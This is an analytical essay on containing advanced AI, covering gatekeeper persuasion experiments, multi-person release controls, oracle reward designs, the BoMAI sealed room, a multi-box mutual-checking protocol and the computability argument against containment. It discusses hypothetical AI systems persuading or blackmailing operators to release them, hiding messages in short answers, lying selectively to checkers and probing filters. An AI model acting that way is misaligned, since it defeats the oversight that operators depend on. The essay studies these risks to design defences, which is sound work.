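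But an average can hide large changes in a few people, and a container with one gatekeeper fails if that person is persuaded. In the 2026 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. These conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes, while a real operator might talk to a system for months.

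*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether AI can persuade people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

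The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across conditions, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither statistically significant. In the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. Models changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but produced action mainly among people who did.

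If containment works similarly, the operator most at risk of being persuaded to release the AI is someone who already sympathises with it and needs only a push to act. This person fits the 2017 guidelines' description of an ideologically motivated employee, so screening should look for such sympathies as well as gullibility. A limit on message length may also protect less well against requests to act than against attempts to change opinions. It seems to reduce persuasion by cutting the number of factual claims, which did little to produce signatures. Nobody has tested this directly, because the experiment with short, slow messages measured only opinions.

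Signing a petition is very different from releasing an AI, because it takes little effort, is legal, and breaks no promise. But the difference is much smaller if the AI asks for something that doesn't look like a release. An operator who would never agree to free the system might connect a disk that the system says it needs for a calculation. Training can teach staff which ordinary actions are dangerous, but only for dangers that the trainers know about.

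### Choosing gatekeepers and limiting their power

The defences needed depend on how socially skilled developers expect the system to be. Yudkowsky's argument assumes only the abilities of a skilled human, but it also assumes a gatekeeper who can release the system alone. The persuasion experiments show that current models can be more persuasive than expert humans in short written conversations with strangers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* assumes a far more capable system, which it compares to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. Even a gatekeeper's altruism would be no protection, because the oracle could offer a world without poverty or disease. The paper therefore advises against relying solely on choosing the least corruptible gatekeeper.

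Adding gatekeepers helps only if they have to agree. If each of five people can release the system alone, the AI has five chances to persuade someone. Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee, but did not run them. In one, each member was able to release the AI but was allowed to only if everyone agreed, and the AI could talk to any member in secret. A better design makes it impossible for one person to release the system alone, for example by requiring two people to use separate keys.

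Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading a gatekeeper in any one conversation. Over 1,000 conversations, a gatekeeper acting alone would release it with a probability of about 63%. If release also requires the approval of a second person whose judgement is independent and equally reliable, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if the second person hears the first one's reasons and agrees half the time, the probability is about 39%. These figures are illustrative, but requiring a second person's approval adds little protection if that person often defers to the first.

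To keep the second judgement independent, developers could have someone read only the transcripts and keep that person's existence secret from the AI and the first gatekeeper. The AI could not then target this person individually, but they would still see its arguments. According to the oracle paper, a superintelligence can also be expected to exploit rivalries and weaknesses within institutions, which could turn a committee's members against each other.

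A compulsory delay would also help. *the ai box box* describes the lone gatekeeper as isolated, close to failure and unclear about the goal, and recommends protection from snap decisions. SoundLogic's change of mind and the 2026 comparison with human experts both support a delay. In that comparison, the models' effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A delay of a few days would probably achieve much less, and the AI would have to stay silent throughout so that it couldn't renew the argument.

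Restricting conversation with the system makes containment depend less on the character of the staff. Developers can limit the length, speed and number of messages, or even allow only yes-or-no answers. Operators can also work from a fixed list of questions and refuse to discuss anything else, including release. The main drawback is that the system becomes less useful, because a system that can't explain its answers is harder to learn from and check.

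Of the three defences, taking away any one person's power to release the system seems the most valuable, because it takes little effort and removes the single gatekeeper on whom Yudkowsky's game depends. Restricting conversation becomes more important as the system's social ability grows, since a sufficiently persuasive AI might persuade every keyholder. Neither defence prevents an organisation from deciding to release the system through its own proper procedures. The oracle paper warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off. The organisation would then have its own reasons to change the rules, and the oracle would not need to persuade the gatekeepers to break them.

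## Can answers from a sealed system be both useful and safe?

If operators never read what the system writes, it can't persuade them, but they also have no reason to run it. This is why Chalmers thought a perfectly leakproof system would be pointless. Any answer they read can change what they do next, so the system can affect the world even if its container is perfect. Yampolskiy said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it is "pretty easy to convert information into actions in the world". Researchers have tried to reduce the danger by limiting what an answer can contain and by designing systems that gain nothing from manipulating the reader.

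### Why an oracle might be easier to make safe

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the companion to *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong argues that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an acting AI different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. That description is far shorter than a full account of human values, so Armstrong suggests that a safe acting AI may be many orders of magnitude harder to build, though he doesn't mean the comparison too literally.

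The argument is about how much developers have to specify, and requiring only accurate answers leaves a lot unspecified. Suppose a chemist asks an oracle for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. Two molecules would work, but one also causes liver failure ten years later. Either is an accurate answer. To rule out the harmful one, the developers have to tell the oracle which side effects matter, so they have to specify some of the values they hoped to leave out. An oracle still has the advantage that it can't build anything itself, so a person has a chance to reject a bad plan.

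Armstrong would add further controls. Developers could restrict the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow any attempt to manipulate them. Allowing a probability to three significant figures would let each answer carry about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, but that might be worthwhile if it saved enough follow-up questions. Resetting the oracle after every run would prevent some long-term plans, because the oracle could not remember its progress. The reset only works if operators don't restore that memory by pasting old answers into new questions.

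Armstrong also expects random checks on a thousand answers to give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, however many questions people ask. If all thousand are correct, the operators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 answers in 1,000 are wrong. But in a set of 100,000 answers, almost 300 could still be wrong. If the oracle tells a single well-placed lie in those 100,000 answers, the check will miss it 99% of the time. Random checks also require questions that people could answer themselves, given time.

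### Safe questions

Yampolskiy built a protocol around such questions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes it as having several levels of communication security, with more restrictions on inputs and outputs at higher levels. Operators start at a high level and move down until they reach the communication they need. The 2017 guidelines lacked this kind of procedure. The protocol's weakness is that a system that seeks more freedom has a reason to behave well until the operators relax the rules, and the operators will want to relax them because each step down makes the system more useful.

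In the 2012 paper that extended Lampson's confinement problem to AI, Yampolskiy calls a question safe if a person could find the answer without the superintelligence. His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years to develop and test. The scientist has no idea which is better and asks the AI which to try first. If the AI picks the wrong one, humanity still gets the cure three years later.

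Tossing a coin would cause an average delay of a year and a half. A truthful answer removes that delay and a lie doubles it, so asking the AI can delay the scientist by at most a year and a half more than the coin's average. The answer also fits into a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy proposed that experts review each question beforehand, and he believed the protocol would prevent leaks even if the AI knew exactly how it worked.

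Few important questions are this simple. The example is safe only because the scientist already has both cures and will test whichever comes first. If one of them has a lethal side effect that the tests would miss, the AI could choose it with a one-bit answer. The reviewers would have to know that every possible answer would lead to an acceptable outcome, and often they would be asking the AI because they don't know that.

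### How much harm can a short answer do?

Ten yes-or-no answers can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different messages, and twenty can form 2²⁰, or about a million. These counts leave out covert channels, such as how long the AI takes to reply.

The comparison with a coin gives a limit on the harm. Suppose the operators would act on a message in the same way if a random-number generator had produced it, and that a random message of *n* bits would lead to disaster with probability *p*. The generator has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing the worst possible message. So *p* is at least 1/2ⁿ times the probability of disaster after the worst message, which means that

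probability of disaster with a malicious oracle ≤ 2ⁿ × *p*

Each yes-or-no answer can at most double the risk. If a random message has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to disaster, then ten answers from a malicious oracle raise the chance to at most about one in a million, and twenty to at most about one in a thousand. By thirty answers, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. With "undetermined" as a third option, the limit exceeds 100% before the twentieth answer.

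A short message is fairly safe if a random answer would do almost no harm, and very dangerous otherwise. Suppose a general asks whether a radar signal is a missile attack and will fire back if the answer is "yes". Answers chosen by coin flip would start a war half the time, and a malicious oracle could start one every time. Shortening the answer doesn't reduce this danger, because it comes from the decision that depends on the answer.

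In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues hoped that heavy containment could use provably secure protocols to keep an AGI's messages too simple for social engineering. They also suggested adding noise to its output to destroy hidden messages. These measures would make it harder for the AGI to persuade people or signal to them secretly, but neither would help the general.

Schroeder de Witt's strategic confinement problem is a version of this difficulty in which the message goes to an accomplice. A customer who can only check that Lampson's bill looks plausible can still limit the total leak to the number of bits a bill can hide times the number of bills. Schroeder de Witt accepts this limit but argues that it limits the harm only when the harm depends on leaking a lot of data, such as a long secret document. In other cases a single bit can do the harm, as with the leaked diagnosis.

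The problem arises only when two parties act strategically, and an honest scientist who reads an oracle's answers is not its accomplice. But other AI systems may also read the answers, including later versions of the same oracle. In that case, each approved answer passes one bit of information to a reader the operators never considered.

Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as agents become more capable. Better monitors mainly help defenders find and narrow leaks, but a more capable agent can exploit whatever leak remains more effectively. This prediction rests on argument rather than experiment, and it may underrate the defenders, who could also use a capable model to work out which facts are dangerous and keep them from the system. Schroeder de Witt concludes that safeguards may have to rely more on shaping agents' incentives than on limiting the capacity of their channels.

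### An oracle that acts as if nobody will read its answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) designs two oracles on the assumption that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape. It also assumes that at least one possible output would eventually get the system released, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle will choose such an output.

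The operators could switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. It would then gain nothing by manipulating them, but it would also gain nothing by answering well. The *counterfactual oracle* solves this by occasionally, at random, hiding an answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic system keeps the hidden answer, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

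*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity the oracle has to predict, *o* is its answer, and *S* is a scoring rule. One suitable rule is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the square of the error. The oracle gets its best expected score by giving the average value it expects *F* to have. Since only erased answers earn anything, the average that matters is the one for a world in which nobody reads the prediction.

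The oracle gains nothing by writing a manipulative message, because people read the message only if it isn't erased, and in that case the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero.

The design also avoids self-fulfilling predictions. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, investors and customers react to a published profit forecast. The company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose it would have earned 6. If the oracle forecasts 6, the company earns

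0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

An oracle rewarded for accuracy after people had read its forecast would look for a self-fulfilling forecast, which here is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would look perfect, but it would have caused much of the profit it predicted. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, the profit that would have resulted if it had said nothing.

Sometimes any of several conflicting predictions would come true if people heard it. If an influential oracle predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank may fail, but if it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money in and the bank may survive. An oracle that only has to be accurate can therefore choose which outcome to bring about, whereas a counterfactual oracle can't gain anything from that choice.

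Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, and scored it only on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on these unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts didn't, because publishing a forecast always pushed profits 30% above it. The experiment confirms that this reward rule trains the network to predict what profits would be if no one read the forecast. It doesn't test the safety claim, because this network couldn't have manipulated anyone.

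The main limitation is that a machine must be able to score the answer without anyone acting on it. The oracle can predict whether a particular treatment will work, but only if doctors still test that treatment after an erasure. It is much less suited to inventing a treatment, because nobody can try an invention they haven't read, which leaves nothing to score. The developers could build an automatic laboratory to test unread inventions, but then the oracle's answers would control a laboratory.

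Operators must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might predict that people will read the second oracle's answer, which could bring back self-fulfilling predictions. The method also requires many questions. If one answer in 100 is erased, the developers need about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers.

The safety argument is valid if the oracle pursues only its reward and cannot tamper with the scoring system. The second condition matters because the design does not limit the length of answers, and the scoring system has to process whatever the oracle writes.

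*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes another way to build a counterfactual oracle. The designers alter the system's model of the world, and the system works out its best choice in the altered world, then makes that choice in the real one. The designers must know which part of the model to alter, which is harder when the system has learned the model on its own.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

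Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, chooses from a list that leaves out any message that could free it. People read every answer, and the oracle earns a reward according to what happens next. For example, the operators might give it a list of companies and ask whose shares will do best over the next week. One possible rule is

*R* = (number of companies − rank of the chosen company) / (number of companies − 1)

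With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for choosing the best performer, 0.5 for the third and 0 for the last.

This oracle can answer questions that would be awkward for the first one. To find the most promising research project, a funder can pay for the oracle's choice and one other project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The funder doesn't have to define success in advance and can just judge the results.

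A sealed system can't safely answer questions whose answers make themselves true. If investors buy whatever shares it names, for example, it can name almost any company and be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. The system also can't safely write an essay or describe a new machine, because nobody could list and check all the possible answers beforehand. Developers could allow any message below a certain length, but they would need to know the length of the shortest dangerous message, which could be a single bit, such as a yes or no to a general asking about a radar signal.

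The oracle must also maximize only its next reward. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless. Using a separate oracle for each answer doesn't necessarily prevent this. For example, developers might trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But if they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both oracles released. To prevent this, the developers have to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

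### The boxed agent

The low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if it optimizes for nothing beyond its current reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies this idea to a more capable system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which can attempt any task that a person can judge by exchanging text with it.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 for each remaining exchange. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. That reward is final before BoMAI can affect anything outside the room, so gaining power over the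 outside world would not increase it.

In the room Cohen and colleagues design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones. Near-vacuums separate the boxes, a metal cage blocks radio waves, and the operator types by interrupting laser beams. If a sensor detects a leak into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues say the job would still be much safer than coal mining. They also consider whether the operator could signal to someone outside by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but a typical person blocks only one every few years.

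BoMAI has to learn how the world works, including that outside events can't affect its reward. It starts with an enormous collection of possible world-models, updates their probabilities as it gains experience, and plans using the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions, which happens less often as BoMAI has less left to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

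BoMAI could still be dangerous if its model were wrong. It might come to believe that its real reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits BoMAI's experience as well as the truth does. BoMAI would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the number.

To discourage such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues give each world-model a starting weight proportional to

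βˡ

where *l* is the amount of memory the model needs to predict events within an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which the rewards depend on outside events has to work out those events before it can predict the rewards, which should take extra memory. If β is 1/2, ten extra memory cells reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of 1,024.

They call a world-model benign if, roughly, the rewards in an episode don't depend on any outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause. Their theorem is that the probability of BoMAI eventually using only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof has three parts:

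- After enough episodes, BoMAI's most probable model predicts accurately.
- If β is small enough, that model very probably uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the real world.
- By assumption, any accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the perfect one.

So the model BoMAI eventually uses must be benign.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption in the third part. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks and found that successful programs tended to use more memory on larger tasks. They don't claim this settles the matter, and they found no data on the case they need, where one environment completely contains another.

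The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the real world is among the models BoMAI considers. The second assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times.

Even if every assumption holds, BoMAI could take a very long time to become safe, and the theorem doesn't give the number of episodes this requires. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still has only this informal argument for the early period. The argument would not carry over to today's language models, because they learn about the outside world from much of the public internet before anyone puts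 them in a sealed room.

A system without ambitions can still give bad answers. BoMAI's reward depends on convincing the operator, so correct answers are rewarded over wrong ones only if the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake and try again, or use a later episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal. This seems too optimistic when people act on the answer before they find the mistake. If the operator leaves the room with a convincing but flawed recipe for a drug, the drug can kill people even though their deaths wouldn't increase BoMAI's reward.

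Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since its objective ignores the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. That works if the operator does nothing, but then the episode produces no useful answer.

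### Superintelligences that check one another

All these designs need a person or machine to judge the answers, which is difficult when the answers are beyond human understanding. Armstrong's companion paper suggests asking several different oracles the same question and preventing them from communicating. The oracles could then deceive the questioner only if they all happened to tell the same lie.

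Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, takes this much further by leaving people out of the checking. The paper proposes keeping several very different superintelligences in separate boxes, where they can't communicate with people and interact with one another only through a shared record. Each can submit a proof that it is aligned, meaning roughly that its aims are good by ordinary human standards. It can also judge other systems' proofs, ask permission to modify itself, and report hidden messages. The largest group of systems that usually agree, which Negozio calls the consistent group, decides by majority vote which judgements were correct, and systems gain or lose reputation accordingly. A system is released once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

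Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each which tyre it was. Honest students will name the same tyre, while liars who didn't prepare for the question probably won't.

The protocol's theorem assumes that any pair of systems with a dishonest member agrees only 50% of the time. If honest systems make independent mistakes 10% of the time, two of them will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Given enough judgements, the two rates are easy to tell apart. With ten systems, at least two of them honest, and 200 judgements, Negozio's formula puts the chance of failing to identify the honest group at no more than about 1%.

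The 50% assumption is very hard to defend. Two dishonest systems that reject every proof will agree 100% of the time. A more careful dishonest system could judge almost every proof honestly, join the consistent group, and lie only about the proof that matters. Negozio argues that isolated systems can converge only on the truth. But Schroeder de Witt's strategic agents coordinate without communicating by relying on knowledge they already share, and superintelligences trained on the same human texts would share a great deal.

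Negozio also dismisses undetected hidden messages on the grounds that nobody received them. But an accomplice could receive one and not report it. The protocol's very large reward for reporting would tempt many accomplices, but perhaps not one that expected to gain more from the plan.

The protocol doesn't provide useful answers from a sealed system either. People get nothing from the superintelligences until one qualifies, and that one is then no longer in a box. Meanwhile, they have to keep every box secure, and Negozio leaves the design of the boxes to others. Negozio concedes that keeping many superintelligences raises the risk that at least one escapes. If each box independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one escape is 9.6% with ten boxes and 63% with a hundred.

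## Does computability theory show that containment is impossible?

Before an answer leaves the container, somebody has to judge whether it is safe to act on. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no algorithm could make this judgement reliably for a superintelligence. They first posted their proof in July 2016. The journal version, published in January 2021, has the same proof but a narrower claim, and the heading "Containment is incomputable" became "Total containment is incomputable". The Max Planck Society then widened the claim again in a press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which said that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible".

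### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts from 1 to 10 stops, but one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never does. The halting problem is to find one method that can always determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

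In modern terms, the argument starts by supposing that somebody has written a program Halt(*T*, *I*) that gives the right answer for every program *T* and input *I*. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes a program *T* and does the opposite of what Halt predicts *T* will do when its input is its own code:

- If Halt(*T*, *T*) predicts that *T* stops, Contrary runs forever.
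- If Halt(*T*, *T*) predicts that *T* runs forever, Contrary stops.

The programmer gives Contrary its own code as input. If Halt predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if Halt predicts that it will run forever, Contrary stops. Halt is wrong either way, so no version of Halt can always be right.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every possible input. Quanta Magazine (2025) summarises the consequence: "Any method that works for some programs will fail for others". Individual programs can still be easy to predict, such as one that counts to 10.

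Turing's proof was about an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. The number of "states" in the table is a measure of the machine's size. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine when given a description of it, much as a laptop can run any software.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs compute. Under Rice's theorem, a property of a program's input-output behaviour is undecidable if it is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is built, such as whether it has fewer than 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

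### The proof

Alfonseca and colleagues write *R* for the AI's program and *D* for its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world. They divide containment into two functions:

- Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(*R*, *D*) calls Harm. It blocks the program if the result is TRUE and allows it to run if the result is FALSE.

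Control is easy to write once Harm exists, so the proof is about Harm. Computing Harm must not hurt anyone, which rules out running the program in the real world and observing the result.

Alfonseca and colleagues then construct a program called HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), which has two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Run HarmHumans(), an operation that harms humans and takes a finite time.

If *T* runs forever on *I*, HaltHarm never gets to HarmHumans(), and nobody is hurt. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. So Harm returns TRUE for HaltHarm exactly when *T* stops on *I*. A Harm function that was always right could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, and since that is impossible, no such function exists.

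*T* could be, for example, a Turing machine with only 25 states, described in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that there is no such number. With this *T*, HaltHarm hurts people only if the conjecture is false, so computing Harm's output would require settling the conjecture.

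The proof holds for arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that *R* can simulate a universal Turing machine, that *D* includes every input such a machine could take, and that the language of *R* contains at least one explicit operation that harms humans. They consider this reasonable and quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine".

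This assumption is too weak for the conclusion, because a system that can run HaltHarm may never run it. A superintelligence might be able to simulate any program and still never carry out the harmful operation. For that system, a one-line program that always returns FALSE would be right for every input. The conclusion holds only if the system would run HaltHarm on whatever *T* and *I* it received. Developers may well not know which kind of system they have, but the theorem doesn't show that they can't find out.

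The proof also depends on containment working. The first step of HaltHarm is harmless because, as Alfonseca and colleagues put it, "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". The 2021 version starts with a hypothetical perfect container in which experts test the AI, and the question is whether they could verify that it is safe to let out. Despite the paper's title, the theorem is about the decision to release the AI and doesn't show whether a container can hold it.

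### What the theorem leaves possible

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". The result depends on that last clause. Sealing a computer off completely, with no terminal for anyone to read, prevents harm through its outputs but also blocks harmless actions, so it doesn't count as containment under this definition. The theorem's standard is the strictest of the three common ones (no unauthorised action, no leak and no harm), with an added ban on false alarms.

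The problem becomes solvable if the filter may block some harmless programs. Suppose it simulates *R* on *D* in isolation for up to a million steps and allows the program to run only if it finishes within that limit without reaching HarmHumans(). Everything the filter allows is harmless because the simulation covered the whole run. The filter blocks HaltHarm whenever *T* takes too long, even if *T* would have run forever and hurt nobody.

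| Filter | Allows harmful programs | Blocks harmless programs | Can it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | Never | Never | No, by the theorem |
| Wall that blocks everything | Never | Always | Yes |
| Filter with a time limit | Never | Whenever they run past the limit | Yes |

A time limit also addresses a worry that Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's coauthors, raised in the press release. He said the containment algorithm would be unusable because operators would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. If the AI stays blocked until the check finishes, operators can treat a missed deadline as a refusal.

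Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, and say that the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They don't distinguish between false alarms and missed dangers. The filter with a time limit makes only false alarms, which are inconvenient but harmless. Even a very low rate of missed dangers would be less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI trying to get past the filter could search for the dangerous programs it misses.

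Building a useful filter is much harder than this example suggests, but for a different reason. Real harm isn't labelled the way the HarmHumans() operation is in the simulated program. A recipe for a poisonous drug is only text until somebody makes the drug and a patient takes it. To detect the harm, the filter would need a definition of harm and a way to predict what chemists and patients will do, both of which the proof assumes.

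Another objection to the theorem is that no real computer has unlimited memory. A computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ configurations. If it is still running after 2ᴹ steps without new input, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever. An observer can therefore find out whether it will stop by waiting 2ᴹ steps, so the halting problem is in principle decidable for every real computer.

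In practice, this check takes too long to be useful. With only 300 bits of memory, the wait could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than any computer could ever carry out. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that checking one computer takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking by a bigger one still. This overstates the memory required, since for a computer with *M* bits of memory, a counter that goes up to 2ᴹ needs only about *M* extra bits.

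### One program or every program

In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge accepts the mathematics, which it traces to Rice, but disputes what follows from it. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers work on particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Researchers have also verified that an operating system was correctly implemented.

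CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs as part of its work. Developers could design an AI that doesn't, and it could still surpass people at every task they routinely face, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they carry out.

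Alfonseca and colleagues had already responded to this in their paper. They argue that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as its input, and use a programming language that can express any program. They think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

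The point about programming languages is weak, because engineers also write operating systems in such languages. The point about the world is stronger. Someone verifying a train timetable can list everything that may happen on the track, but nobody can list everything that may happen in an epidemic. This is a difficulty in describing the world, though, and it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

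Since 2021, AI systems have come closer to the paper's assumption in one respect, because coding agents now write and run programs their developers have never seen. Developers can still limit how long each program runs and what it can access.

CSER's reply is also only partly reassuring, because it acknowledges that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice. A trained neural network is a particular program, but its developers did not write its rules by hand, and they understand those rules poorly. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that people would have a "roughly zero" chance against a superintelligence if they had to control a finished machine they knew nothing about, but that fortunately they are not in that position. The paper warns that increasingly opaque models could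 put developers close to it.

### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle from 1962. Among all Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. In 2021, mathematicians had identified the busy beaver only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine then known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others had not been successfully analysed, and one of those might have written more before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that if machines this small are so hard to analyse, it should be harder still to determine whether a superintelligence with an enormous number of states can do harm.

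In spring 2024, an online collaboration called bbchallenge settled the five-state case by proving that the old champion is the true winner. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the proof. Blanchard and colleagues explain that it covers 181,385,789 machines. General-purpose methods dealt with all but 13, and people wrote an individual proof for each of those. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. In 1990, the researcher Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove the result. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), volunteers finished translating the proof into a second proof assistant in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude did most of the translation.

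The six-state case is still open, with 1,303 machines unresolved as of 30 October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The 2021 paper gives a six-state record of more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, which researchers have since far surpassed. Whether Antihydra, one of the unresolved machines, stops depends on how a certain number sequence behaves, and questions of this type are notoriously hard.

The five-state proof supports CSER's side of the argument. Although the general problem is undecidable, people worked out the answer for every five-state machine by inventing new methods for the difficult ones. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that the complexity of these methods must grow without limit as *n* increases. But a busy beaver proof has to cover every machine of a given size, while developers need an answer only for the system they have built. A million-state machine that just prints a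 long message is easier to analyse than Antihydra, which has six states.

Other programs defeat analysis for a deeper reason. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds one. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that ZF cannot prove that this machine runs forever, unless ZF is contradictory. CSER points out that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. Engineers have no reason to make that effort, but an AI that wanted to confuse its checkers might. A filter with a time limit would still block the program.

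### Does Rice's theorem apply to containment?

Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* objects to both uses of the theorem, which covers only the outputs a program gives for each input. Intelligence seems to depend on speed as well. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, even if its answers were the same.

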